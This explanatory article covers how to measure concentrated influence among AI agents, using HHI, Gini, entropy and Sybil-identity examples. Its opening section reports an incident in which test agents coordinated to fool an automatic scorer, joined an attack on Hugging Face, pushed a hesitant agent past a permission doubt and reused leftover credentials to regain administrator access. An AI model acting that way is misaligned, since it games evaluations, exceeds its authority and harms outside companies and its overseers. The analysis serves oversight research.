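# Measuring how concentrated influence is among AI agents

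## What it means for influence to be concentrated among AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as running code, reading files and sending messages. Companies run agents in groups, from a handful that check one another's work to tens of thousands at a time. The agents in a group may vote, argue, hand out tasks or copy one another, and some may affect what the group does far more than others. Influence is concentrated when a few agents account for most of it.

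Measuring how concentrated influence is among AI agents means scoring each agent's influence and then summarizing the scores in a single number. Economists long ago developed ways to summarize incomes and market shares like this. Scoring influence is harder because "influence" can mean several things, and an agent may have a lot of one kind and none of another.

### An incident with 1,200 agents

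In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a shared server where they could leave each other messages, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models whose investigators spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the same day. In a longer technical report, OpenAI added that on 19 July, in a separate test run, agents built on a different model found credentials and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access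 to OpenAI's own research systems.

If a few agents steered the rest, an obvious candidate is the agent called PHASEONE for short. About ten hours after starting the message board, another agent handed its notes to PHASEONE, a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE then began giving out work. Axios, in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), called it the "new boss" of a "sprawling hierarchy". Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title as METR's report that PHASEONE "orchestrated a significant fraction of this cheating research". The "cheating research" was the agents' efforts to fool the test's automatic scorer.

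METR estimates that PHASEONE sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July. An equal split among 1,200 agents would have given each less than 0.1%, so 10% is a large share for one agent, although the others still sent 90%. PHASEONE also "was not a primary coordinator of the attack" on Hugging Face; an AI classifier identified eleven other agents as the most important.

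PHASEONE's influence looks larger when the count includes work that other agents passed on. Agents that took its assignments often gave parts of them to others, and 9 of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE. That is 30%, though with a sample this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to nearly 50%.

Neither figure shows what the agents would have done without PHASEONE. Many were already working on the same projects before it assigned them. But one line of research into how the scorer worked had largely stopped, and resumed only when PHASEONE made it a priority and put new agents in charge. So PHASEONE probably mattered a lot for some projects and little for others. All of this is uncertain, because METR had to leave most of the reading to AI agents and worried that their summaries might "exaggerate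 the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities".

### Four things called influence

Part of the disagreement over PHASEONE is about words. People who call an agent influential may mean any of four things.

One kind of influence is formal say, which is what a decision rule grants an agent, such as a vote, a heavier vote or a veto. The message board had no set decision rules, but its users improvised some. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the others to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first dropped the idea. In a different case, an agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Every reader of the board formally had a veto over that plan, but none of them could use it in practice.

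Authority to act is the ability to do something without anyone's agreement, for instance because the agent holds the only key. Some teams on the board named an "owner" as the only agent allowed to change a shared file. When one owner went silent and its file vanished, a teammate with a spare copy hesitated over whether to break the rule, announced a countdown, and then restored the file.

An agent's causal effect is how much the other agents, or the final outcome, would have changed if it had behaved differently. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it doubted it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. This looks like a clear case of one agent influencing another.

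Most cases are less clear. METR had an AI sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. The AI tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour. Agents that run on the same model and face the same problem can act alike without a leader. For example, METR believes that two agents on the board invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart.

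The last quantity is an agent's share of visible activity, such as messages sent, tasks assigned or words written. It is the easiest to measure because the logs already contain it, but the result depends heavily on what one counts. The records that METR analysed held about 1.2 million entries, but over a million of these were fragments of some 5,900 files, which the agents had to split up to post. An agent that uploaded one big file may therefore outrank an agent that directed hundreds of others if one counts entries.

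The four differed most in the events of 19 July. The earlier agents had no vote, authority or activity in the later run, but they had a large causal effect on it because what they left behind was so useful.

An invented example shows all four together. Agents A, B, C and D maintain a piece of software and decide on 20 proposed releases. A has two votes, B and C have one each, and D has none. A release needs three of the four votes, so none can pass without A's votes. Only B has the key needed to publish a release. D reads the test results and writes the summary that the others see before they vote, and C does most of the talking. An experimenter estimates causal effect by rerunning each decision several times, each time reversing what one agent says in the discussion and letting the rest of the process continue.

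| Agent | Votes | Holds the key | Decisions changed, of 20 | Messages, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | no | 1 | 15 |
| B | 1 | yes | 0 | 10 |
| C | 1 | no | 1 | 70 |
| D | 0 | no | 8 | 5 |

A different agent ranks first in each column. D comes last by votes and by messages, yet it changes four times as many decisions as the other three together. Even the causal column depends on what the experimenter chose to interfere with. If the experimenter had reversed B's use of the key instead of B's messages, B could have changed all 20 decisions.

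### Four choices in any measurement

Three terms make it possible to state the choices exactly. An *influence score* is a number that tells how much one agent affects what the population decides or does, under a stated definition. An agent's *influence share* is its score divided by the sum of all the agents' scores:

share of agent *i* = score of agent *i* ÷ (sum of all scores)

In the example, D's causal score is 8 and the four scores add up to 10, so D's share is 0.8. A *concentration measure* is a formula that turns the list of shares into one number. The simplest is the largest share, which is 0.5 for votes, 1 for the key, 0.8 for decisions changed and 0.7 for messages.

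Shares do not measure the overall level of influence. Suppose the experimenter had rerun 200 decisions and found the same counts of 1, 0, 1 and 8. D would still have a share of 0.8, though it would have changed only 4% of the decisions. A high share of very little influence is not much to worry about, so the raw scores are worth keeping next to the shares.

Measuring concentration requires deciding what counts as one agent. The figure of 1,200 counts separate runs, each with its own task and memory. But METR found that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model and about 5% were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting by model therefore gives two agents, one of which accounts for nearly all the runs, and counting by owner leaves only OpenAI. Indices of how much power companies hold over AI measure something different, since a single firm can dominate the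 market while no agent leads in any of the groups it runs. At first, METR's investigators also did not know whether each name on the board stood for one agent throughout, and they took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project.

The concentration of influence also depends on which outcomes are counted and over what period. PHASEONE was central to the research on fooling the scorer but marginal to the attack on Hugging Face, so a single score that pooled the two would not accurately describe its role in either. The period matters because PHASEONE's share of assignments fell by about three quarters in two days.

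How to score each agent's influence depends on the setting. Where agents vote, the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices score each one by how often its vote could change the result. Where an experimenter can rerun the system, intervention gives a causal score, as in the example above. After an incident there are often only records, which have to be interpreted. In one attempt at this, METR had an AI classifier rate each reading of a message from 1 to 5 by how much the reader changed what it did, then squared the ratings before adding them up. One reading rated 5 therefore counted as much as 25 readings rated 1, rather than five. METR added up the results by project and by hour. Adding them up by author would give every agent an influence score, but that score would rest on the classifier's guess about what the reader would otherwise have done.

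A summary of how concentrated influence is should use every agent's score, because one agent's share doesn't show how influence is distributed among the others. For example, PHASEONE's share fell from 20% to 5%, which METR attributes partly to PHASEONE's own reduced activity and partly to other large coordinators becoming busier. The fall alone doesn't show whether influence on the board spread out to hundreds of agents or just moved to three or four other large coordinators. The best-known measures that use all the scores are the Herfindahl index and the Gini coefficient.

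### Why measure it

A group that depends on a few agents can fail when they do. The agents on the board seem to have understood this, since the founder passed on its notes while it still had some budget left. Dependence also spreads mistakes. The agents' virtual machines sometimes reset unexpectedly, many at a time. One agent became convinced that it could predict the next big wave of resets from the interval between the previous two. It persuaded others to speed up their plans, but no wave came at the time it predicted.

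Overseers have the opposite interest, because they may want to know which agents to stop. The incident does not show whether losing the main attack coordinators reduced activity. All eleven had stopped running by early on 12 July, and activity then dropped, but a large fraction of the other agents on the board stopped at about the same time, for reasons METR could not determine.

A second worry is capture, because whoever controls the agents that others obey, or the model that most of them run on, controls much of what the group does. OpenAI concluded that its agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents", which makes a trusted name useful to an impostor. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents on the board began signing their messages cryptographically.

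A related problem is the loss of independent checks. In principle, any of the 1,200 agents could have raised the alarm. METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did. This is hard to attribute to PHASEONE or any other coordinator. Most of the agents were copies of one model, and copies are likely to share blind spots. A measure that treats each copy as a separate agent would miss this kind of concentration.

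Concentration is not bad in itself. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of the three is right about 79% of the time, so the group does better if the other two follow the best-informed agent. A single agent's power to block can also be useful, as when one veto stopped the email to the dataset's owner. Spreading influence out also doesn't make a group safe. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Some of the trouble on the board came from agents that took no orders. OpenAI quotes one complaining that another's programs were blocking its work and that its requests to pause had been ignored.

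## Turning shares of influence into one number: the Herfindahl and Gini measures

### The Herfindahl index and the effective number of agents

The Herfindahl index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared influence shares. For *n* agents with shares *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

In the invented software team of agents A to D, the votes gave shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so their HHI is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0² = 0.375. The HHI is 1 when one agent has all the influence and 1/*n* when *n* agents have equal shares. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so one agent with a share of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the index, while three agents with 0.1 each add 0.03 in total.

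Albert Hirschman used the square root of this sum in 1945 to study countries' trade, and Orris Herfindahl used the sum itself in 1950 to study the US steel industry. Competition authorities write the shares as percentages, so their HHI has a maximum of 10,000 instead of 1.

The HHI can also be read as a probability. If the scores count assignments sent, it is the chance that two assignments picked at random, with replacement, were sent by the same agent.

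Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the effective number of agents, which is how many agents with equal shares would produce the same HHI. For the votes it is 1 ÷ 0.375, or about 2.7. The effective number can distinguish between the two possibilities that PHASEONE's 5% share of assignments on 11 July left open. If four other coordinators had split the remaining 95% equally, the HHI would have been about 0.23 and the effective number about 4.4. If the other 1,199 agents had split it equally, the HHI would have been about 0.003 and the effective number about 307.

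The HHI depends on two things, the number of agents and how much their scores vary. To see this, let the scores be *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, with mean μ and standard deviation σ (dividing by *n* in the variance). The scores add up to *n*μ, so

HHI = (*x*₁² + … + *x*ₙ²) ÷ (*n*μ)²

The variance σ² is the mean of the squared scores minus μ², so the squared scores add up to *n*(σ² + μ²). Putting that in gives

HHI = *n*(σ² + μ²) ÷ (*n*²μ²) = (1 + CV²) ÷ *n*

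where CV, the coefficient of variation, is σ/μ. The votes 2, 1, 1 and 0 have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, so the formula gives 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375, as before. In a group of fixed size only the CV matters. Between groups of different sizes, *n* often matters much more.

### The Gini coefficient

The Italian statistician Corrado Gini introduced his coefficient in 1912, according to *Exploring the impact of multi-agent wealth exchange model on inequality reduction* (2025). Its usual definition uses the Lorenz curve, which plots, for each fraction *p*, the share of all influence held by the least influential fraction *p* of agents. The curve is a straight diagonal when all agents have equal influence and falls below that diagonal otherwise. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve.

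There is also a version without a graph, which *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a study of a decentralised AI network, gives alongside the Lorenz one. Average the absolute difference between the scores over all pairs of agents, counting each agent's pairing with itself, and divide by twice the mean score. For calculation by hand it is easiest to sort the shares from smallest to largest and use

Gini = 2 × (1 × *s*₁ + 2 × *s*₂ + … + *n* × *s*ₙ) ÷ *n* − (*n* + 1) ÷ *n*

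For the votes, the sorted shares are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The sum in brackets is 0 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 2 = 3.25, so the Gini is 6.5 ÷ 4 − 5 ÷ 4 = 0.375. The HHI is also 0.375, but this is a coincidence.

In a small group this coefficient cannot get close to 1. If one agent has everything, the bracket is *n*, and the formula gives 2 − (*n* + 1)/*n*, which is (*n* − 1)/*n*. The maximum is therefore 0.5 for two agents, 0.75 for four and 0.999 for a thousand. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) gives a worked example in which shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have a Gini of 0.267, and shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have a Gini of 0.400. These are an agent's probabilities for three possible answers rather than shares of influence, but the arithmetic is the same. The maximum for three shares is 0.667, so a Gini of 0.4 is more concentrated than a reader used to national income statistics might assume.

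Multiplying the Gini by *n*/(*n* − 1) raises its maximum from (*n* − 1)/*n* to 1, and some authors do this by default. Ray (2021), in *Notes on “Notes on the Gini Coefficient(s)”*, counts 13 coefficients that Gini produced, two of which are in wide use. One divides the summed differences by *n*² and the other by *n*(*n* − 1). They always agree on which of two groups of the same size is more unequal, but they can disagree when the sizes differ. Suppose one of two agents has everything, and a group of ten has an uncorrected Gini of 0.6. The uncorrected formula gives the pair 0.5, so the ten rank as more unequal. The corrected formula gives the pair 1 and the ten 0.67, so the pair ranks as more unequal. Anyone comparing groups of different sizes has to say which formula they used.

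### Top-k share and entropy

Another common summary is the top-*k* share, the combined share of the *k* most influential agents. It is easy to explain, but it doesn't show how influence is split within the top *k* or among everyone else. For this reason, an older version of the US merger guidelines, in *1.5 Concentration and Market Shares*, used the HHI rather than the top-four share.

Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, is the sum of each share multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign changed. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives another effective number of agents. This number is never lower than the one from the HHI, because squaring gives small shares much less weight than the logarithm does.

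Here are the measures for the four scores of the software team.

| Score | Largest share | HHI | Effective number (from HHI) | Effective number (from entropy) | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 0.50 | 0.375 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.375 |
| Holding the key | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.750 |
| Decisions changed | 0.80 | 0.660 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.600 |
| Messages | 0.70 | 0.525 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.500 |

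By every measure, influence is most concentrated when scored by the key, followed by decisions changed, messages, and votes. With four agents and shares this simple, the choice of score matters far more than the choice of measure.

### Where the measures disagree

The choice of measure starts to matter when groups differ in size or contain many agents with little or no influence.

| Population | Gini | HHI | Effective number |
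|---|---|---|---|
| 2 equal agents | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1,000 equal agents | 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 2 equal agents and 998 idle ones | 0.998 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 500 equal agents and 500 idle ones | 0.5 | 0.002 | 500 |
| 1 agent with half the influence, 999 sharing the rest equally | 0.499 | 0.25 | 4 |

If two agents share all the influence equally, the Gini is 0, the same as for a thousand agents with equal influence. If 998 agents with no influence are added to the two, the Gini rises to 0.998, although the same two agents still decide everything. The HHI stays at 0.5 because a share of zero adds zero to the sum. In the formula with the CV, the added agents raise CV² from 0 to 499 and *n* from 2 to 1,000, and the two changes cancel.

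The last two rows have almost the same Gini, but in one population 500 active agents each have at most 0.2% of the influence, while in the other a single agent has half. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objected to the Gini on these grounds in *Against overuse of the Gini coefficient* (2021), arguing that it mixes the problem of people lacking resources with the separate problem of power being concentrated in a few hands. The essay *utilitarian inequality metrics* makes a related objection about measuring income inequality, that countries with very different distributions can all have a Gini of 0.1.

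The Gini measures how unequal the agents' shares of influence are, and the HHI measures how few agents hold most of the influence. The HHI seems the better fit for most worries about AI agents, such as capture or dependence on a few of them. The Gini is more useful when membership is fixed and the question is whether everyone takes part, as on a panel of reviewers.

The HHI can also hide how much influence the largest agent has. An effective number of about 4 may mean four equal agents, or one agent with half the influence and 999 others splitting the rest evenly. Stopping the largest agent removes a quarter of the influence in the first case and half in the second. Reporting the largest share alongside the HHI distinguishes the two cases.

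Experiments show the same disagreement. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, ran groups of 8 to 512 agents on shared tasks and measured how much of the reasoning each agent contributed. Between groups of 8 and groups of 512, the Gini rose from 0.20 to 0.39 and the effective number fell from 88% of the group size to 64%, so the larger groups were more unequal by both figures. But the effective number itself rose from about 7 agents to about 330, so the reasoning was also spread across far more agents.

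### Which agents to include

Because idle agents move the Gini so much, its value depends on who belongs in the population. There is an exact formula for this. If *m* of *n* agents have any influence at all, then

Gini over all agents = 1 − (*m* ÷ *n*) × (1 − Gini over the active agents)

Suppose OpenAI's test in July ran 24,000 agents, and the 1,200 on the message board had equal influence there. Then the Gini is 0 over the board's users and 0.95 over all the agents in the test. Both figures are correct, but the 0.95 mostly reflects how many agents never found the server.

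Buterin's essay is also relevant to this choice because it is about online communities, where the Gini can mislead even more than it does for countries. Someone with almost no income is probably badly off, but a member of an online community who hardly takes part may just have other interests. Similarly, an idle agent may just have had a different task. It is reasonable to leave out idle agents that had no reason to take part, but agents that tried and were ignored belong in the population because their lack of influence is part of what the Gini should measure.

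Top shares have the same problem when *k* is a percentage. Venkatesh and Cui calculated the share of the top 10% both among active agents and among all agents. Idle agents add nothing to the total, so the two calculations differ only in how many agents make up the top 10%. If 40 of 100 agents are active, the top 10% is four agents when only active ones are counted and ten when all are. They used the active-only calculation to check that idle agents had not produced their result, and the top 10% of active agents still did well over 10% of the work.

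Idle agents don't affect the HHI, but leaving out agents that do have influence distorts it. Suppose the logs cover only three agents, each with 10% of the true total. The HHI calculated from these logs is 0.33, although the three agents contribute only 0.03 to the HHI of the whole population. *The Agentic Economy* (2026), which has a similar gap in its data on AI investment, calculates an HHI for the three leading countries and states that the result should not be treated as a global figure. An HHI from partial logs should likewise be labeled as covering only the logged agents.

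### How much of the figure is chance

Scores often come from small counts, which make any population look concentrated. If 1,200 agents are all equally likely to send each of 1,200 assignments, some will send three or four by luck and more than a third will send none. The Gini will be about 0.52 and the effective number about 600, even though no agent has any advantage. With an average of 100 assignments per agent, the Gini falls to about 0.06 and the effective number rises to nearly 1,190. A Gini of 0.5 is therefore strong evidence of leadership only when the log contains many assignments per agent.

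Comparing samples of the same size rules out sample size as the cause of a difference in Gini. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) did this with populations of agents that chose among 48 songs, either independently or under social influence. The independent baseline came from 1,000 random samples of 720 agents each, the same size as the populations under influence. Across 13 language models, the Gini of the songs' market shares averaged 0.446 without influence and 0.794 with strong influence. These figures measure how concentrated popularity was among the songs, not how concentrated influence was among the agents, because a few songs can win most of the choices even if every agent has the same small effect on the others.

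The random samples in that study are an example of the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate uncertainty. To put an interval around a Gini for 22 agents, an analyst draws 22 agents at random from the list, allowing repeats, calculates the Gini of the draw, and repeats the process thousands of times. The range of the middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval. Because an agent can be drawn more than once, the Gini of a draw is slightly too low on average, by about 1 part in *n*, where *n* is the number of agents.

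Resampling agents shows how much the figure might change with a different set of agents of the same kind. If only the listed agents are of interest, the remaining uncertainty is in each agent's score, and resampling decisions is the right way to measure it. In the software team, if the ten changes that A, C and D made fell on ten different decisions, resampling the 20 decisions gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1 for D's share of 0.8. D is probably the most influential agent by this score, but 20 decisions are too few to say by how much.

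### An agent economy with 22 seats

Lei and Lei (2026), in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, applied several of these measures to AITRAP, a public platform launched in October 2026. On AITRAP, 22 agents earn credits by posting pieces of reasoning, called "nodes", that build on one another. Each agent occupies a "seat", and each seat runs a different language model. By 26 October, the agents had written about 96,000 nodes. Lei Zhenbing, the first author, created and runs the platform. This gave the study full access to the data but also created a conflict of interest, which the paper discloses.

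On 22 October the Gini was 0.745 for the number of nodes each seat had written, which measures volume, and 0.582 for the platform's "node activity score". The paper gives no formula for the activity score, but it seems to depend heavily on how often later nodes continue a seat's work, since one node with about 5,960 continuations had a score almost equal to that number. The two measures can differ widely, as they did for four seats on 25 October.

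| Seat | Nodes written | Activity score | Score per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| traeglm | 33,952 | 20,141 | 0.59 |
| agentglm | 2,928 | 18,907 | 6.5 |
| qwenwork | 8 | 7,782 | 973 |
| mulerun_sa_v3 | 3,533 | 178 | 0.05 |

One seat wrote about a third of all the nodes, which raises the Gini of the node counts. That seat also has the highest activity score, but agentglm scored nearly as high with less than a tenth as many nodes. Lei and Lei attribute the lower Gini of the activity score to taxes and refunds, which even out the rewards. Judging by the table, it may also be lower simply because a seat can score well while writing very little. The activity score is probably a better measure of influence than the node count, and a study that only counted nodes would have ranked qwenwork, which wrote only eight, near the bottom.

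The 95% interval for the Gini runs from 0.41 to 0.72 for the activity score and from 0.57 to 0.84 for the node counts. Lei and Lei calculated these intervals by drawing seats at random. They acknowledge that the 22 seats were the platform's whole population, so the intervals only make sense if the seats stand for others that might have taken part. The overlap between the intervals doesn't show that the two scores are equally concentrated. Because both scores come from the same seats, a proper test would calculate the difference between the two Ginis in each draw. Both Ginis use the uncorrected formula, which has a maximum of 21/22 here. Correcting it would raise the activity score's Gini from 0.582 to 0.61 and the node counts' from 0.745 to 0.78.

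Idle seats may also raise the Gini here. On 25 October, when the activity score's Gini was 0.577, the platform's heartbeat signal showed 6 of the 22 seats as dead. If those six scored zero, the Gini among the other 16 was about 0.42.

In Lei and Lei's study, four seats held 97.2% of the activity score on 19 October, and by 25 October the top four held 49.4%. The study gives no Gini for 19 October, but the top-four share sets limits on the other measures. Four of 22 seats are 18.2% of the total, so the Gini must have been at least 0.972 − 0.182 = 0.79. The HHI must have been at least 0.236, its value if the four had equal shares, so the effective number of seats was at most 4.2. On 25 October the top ten seats held about 92%, which together with the top-four share puts the effective number between roughly 8 and 11. All of these measures indicate that concentration fell substantially within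 six days.

The platform changed its tax on 19 October, and two days later it changed its rewards and the rule by which some agents choose what to do, so the study does not show which change, if any, caused the fall. Lei and Lei also did not archive the data behind the 97.2% figure, so nobody can recheck it.

### Whether any value is too high

The best-known thresholds for the HHI come from merger control. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800 (0.01 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1). They also presume this if the merged firm has over 30% of the market and the HHI rises by more than 100 points. The companies can try to rebut the presumption. These thresholds are still current. Axinn's *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect* reports that the Federal Trade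 Commission's chairman kept the guidelines after the change of administration, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* describes them as still shaping reviews.

When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the HHI rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² replaces *a*² + *b*². The same holds when two apparent agents turn out to be one.

The thresholds are policy choices and have changed over time. The 1982 guidelines called a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the 2010 version presumed harm only when a merger left the index above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200. In 2023 the authorities returned to the older figures, which they thought better reflected the law and the risk to competition.

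We have little reason to expect the antitrust threshold of 0.18 to mean anything for AI agents. It corresponds to between five and six equal firms, so any team of five agents or fewer exceeds it even if all have equal influence. In a population of 1,200 agents, if one had 40% of the influence and the others shared the rest equally, the HHI would be only 0.16. Antitrust authorities worry that a merger removes a competitor or makes it easier for the remaining firms to coordinate. Agents on one team, however, are usually supposed to coordinate, and the danger is that they depend on a faulty or compromised member.

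Nobody seems to have justified an HHI or Gini threshold for agents. Lei and Lei compare their results with a Gini of 0.7 and a top-four share of 90%, but they took both numbers from discussions on the platform and call them reference points. Justifying a threshold would require data on how often groups with different levels of concentration fail or fall under someone's control, and the threshold would probably differ for votes, keys and causal effect. Without such data, an HHI is most informative when compared with the same group's earlier HHI or with the value that chance alone would give for that many agents and decisions.

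## Deciding what counts as one agent

The HHI and the Gini both start from a list of influence scores, so they depend on who gets a separate line on the list. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how much difference this can make. Within days of opening in late January 2026, the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found the site's database open to anyone and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that it listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents.

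If all the agents had equal influence, the effective number of agents would be 1.5 million, but the effective number of owners would be at most 17,000. It could be far lower, because the average of 88 agents per owner doesn't show how many the largest owners had. Wiz found no limit on how fast one person could register agents. If one owner had registered 500,000 of them and the other owners had shared the rest equally, the effective number of owners would be about 9.

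Both counts are uncertain. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human operator as optional, so some owners may be missing from the 17,000. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 agents, roughly 12% of those registered, posted or commented during its observation period. Some of the "agents" may also have been people. Gal Nagli of Wiz said in a Fortune report (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post.

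### Five possible units

An analyst can count running instances, accounts, roles, models or owners. A running instance is one copy of a model at work, with its own task and memory. An account is a name under which a platform records activity, and several instances may use it. A role is a position, such as reviewer, that different instances can hold in turn. The model is the trained system that the instances are copies of, and the owner is the person or company that runs the instances.

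Suppose 24 instances take one-hour turns approving changes to a shared piece of software, and each approves the same number of changes. They log in through six accounts, with four instances to an account. Three companies own two accounts each. Eighteen of the instances run on one model and six on another.

| Unit | Number of units | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 24 | 0.042 | 24 |
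| Account | 6 | 0.167 | 6 |
| Owner | 3 | 0.333 | 3 |
| Model | 2 | 0.625 | 1.6 |
| Role | 1 | 1.000 | 1 |

The same records look dispersed when counted by instance and completely concentrated when counted by role. The right unit depends on the concern. It is the model if the concern is blind spots shared by copies of a model, and mostly the owner if the concern is capture. A platform deciding whom to suspend needs a count by account, and a count by role shows which position would halt the work if it were vacant. Instances are the right unit when failures are local, as when one virtual machine resets.

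Going from instances to accounts to owners can only raise the HHI or leave it unchanged, because each step merges smaller units into larger ones. Models don't fit into this order, because one company may run several models and many companies may run the same one. A population can therefore have thousands of owners and still depend on a single model.

There is a good case for counting by owner on Moltbook, because human-written configuration files set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules (*When Agents Talk*, 2026). But some owners probably give their agents a lot of latitude, so counting by owner may exaggerate how much control the largest owners have.

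Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection and gets help from other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because something in the group has been using a defense contractor's network. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one agent or as eighteen. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each AI action to a responsible human, and by that standard all eighteen count as the user's. "Thick" identity sorts the AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. They argue that this is also necessary, because agents make many decisions that no human reviews, and penalties deter an agent only if they fall on the right one.

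A thick unit is probably closest to what people mean by "one agent", but logs don't record goals. There may also be no single correct answer. *The Pando Problem* compares AIs to Pando, a grove of genetically identical aspens that can be counted as one organism or many trees, depending on the purpose.

### Four accounts that may be one operator

Studies of Moltbook often count each account as one agent. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), for instance, found that the busiest account made 6,384 posts in 15 days, but did not check that every account belonged to an AI. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) looked for accounts that shared an operator.

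Four accounts wrote 11.4%, 9.9%, 7.6% and 3.5% of about 406,000 comments. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Nearly all of their comments with usable timestamps were from 5 February. Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts. However, their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li acknowledges could mean several operators, or one who deliberately varied the prompts. The timing makes some kind of coordination very likely, but it can't distinguish one person from a small team.

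The four accounts, which posted 32.4% of the comments, contribute 0.030 to the HHI if they are separate and 0.105 if one operator runs them all. If the other comments came from thousands of small, unrelated accounts, treating the four as one operator lowers the effective number of commenters from about 34 to between 9 and 10.

In a larger set of 447,000 comments, 39% have no author name. Those comments would add about 0.15 to the HHI if one actor wrote them all, and almost nothing if thousands of actors did.

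### How splitting changes the HHI and the Gini

Accounts like these four are *Sybil identities* if one actor secretly controls them. An actor can create them by splitting its influence among several names. Suppose two actors have scores of 10 each, and one splits its score between two identities, giving them 9 and 1. The HHI falls from 0.50 to 0.455, indicating less concentration, but the Gini rises from 0 to 0.30, indicating more inequality, although both actors have the same influence as before.

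Splitting an actor into two with shares *a* and *b* always lowers the HHI by 2*ab*, the same amount that merging them would raise it.

Splitting one identity into two can raise or lower the Gini. Suppose two actors each score 10, and one splits its score into 9 and 1. Creating an empty identity gives (10, 10, 0) and raises the Gini from 0 to 0.33, as adding idle agents always does. Moving 1 to the new identity then lowers the Gini to 0.30, so the split raises it overall. With scores of 5 and 10, splitting the 10 into two fives lowers the Gini overall. The empty identity raises it from 0.17 to 0.44, but moving 5 into that identity makes all three scores equal, and the Gini drops to 0. An empty identity doesn't change the HHI, and moving part of the score into it lowers the HHI, so the split always lowers it.

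If no two actors share an account, the HHI by account is never higher than the HHI by actor, so an analyst who misses some Sybil identities will understate concentration. The Gini by account can be higher or lower than the Gini by actor, and an analyst can't tell which without knowing who owns each account.

### Why no measure is immune

Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues asked in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) whether a better measure could avoid the problem. One of their examples is Bitcoin, which critics have called more unequal than any human society based on a Gini coefficient of 0.88. But bitcoin.org advises users to use a new address for every payment, so inequality among addresses may differ greatly from inequality among people.

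They treat a measure as a continuous function that turns a list of amounts, of any length, into one number. The amounts are wealth in their paper, but influence scores work the same way. Economists usually want such a measure to satisfy four axioms:

- Scale independence: multiplying every amount by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Population insensitivity: duplicating the whole list changes nothing, so (5, 10) and (5, 10, 5, 10) get the same value.
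- Symmetry: the order of the list doesn't matter.
- The transfer principle: moving some of a larger amount to a smaller one, without reversing which is larger, lowers the measure.

The uncorrected Gini satisfies all four. The HHI satisfies all except population insensitivity, since duplicating the list halves it.

Yaish and colleagues call a measure Sybil-proof if its value stays the same however the actors split their amounts among identities. They prove that no Sybil-proof measure satisfies the transfer principle. For example, a single actor with a total of 1 can appear as (0.9, 0.1) or as (0.5, 0.5), and a Sybil-proof measure must give both lists the same value. But the transfer principle requires a lower value for (0.5, 0.5), because moving 0.4 from the larger identity to the smaller one turns the first list into the second. The two requirements conflict because the same list could describe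 one actor or two.

A measure still can't be Sybil-proof under the weaker requirement that it be zero when all amounts are equal and positive otherwise. Such a measure must give (5, 10) a positive value, but the second actor can split its 10 into two 5s, producing (5, 5, 5), which must get zero.

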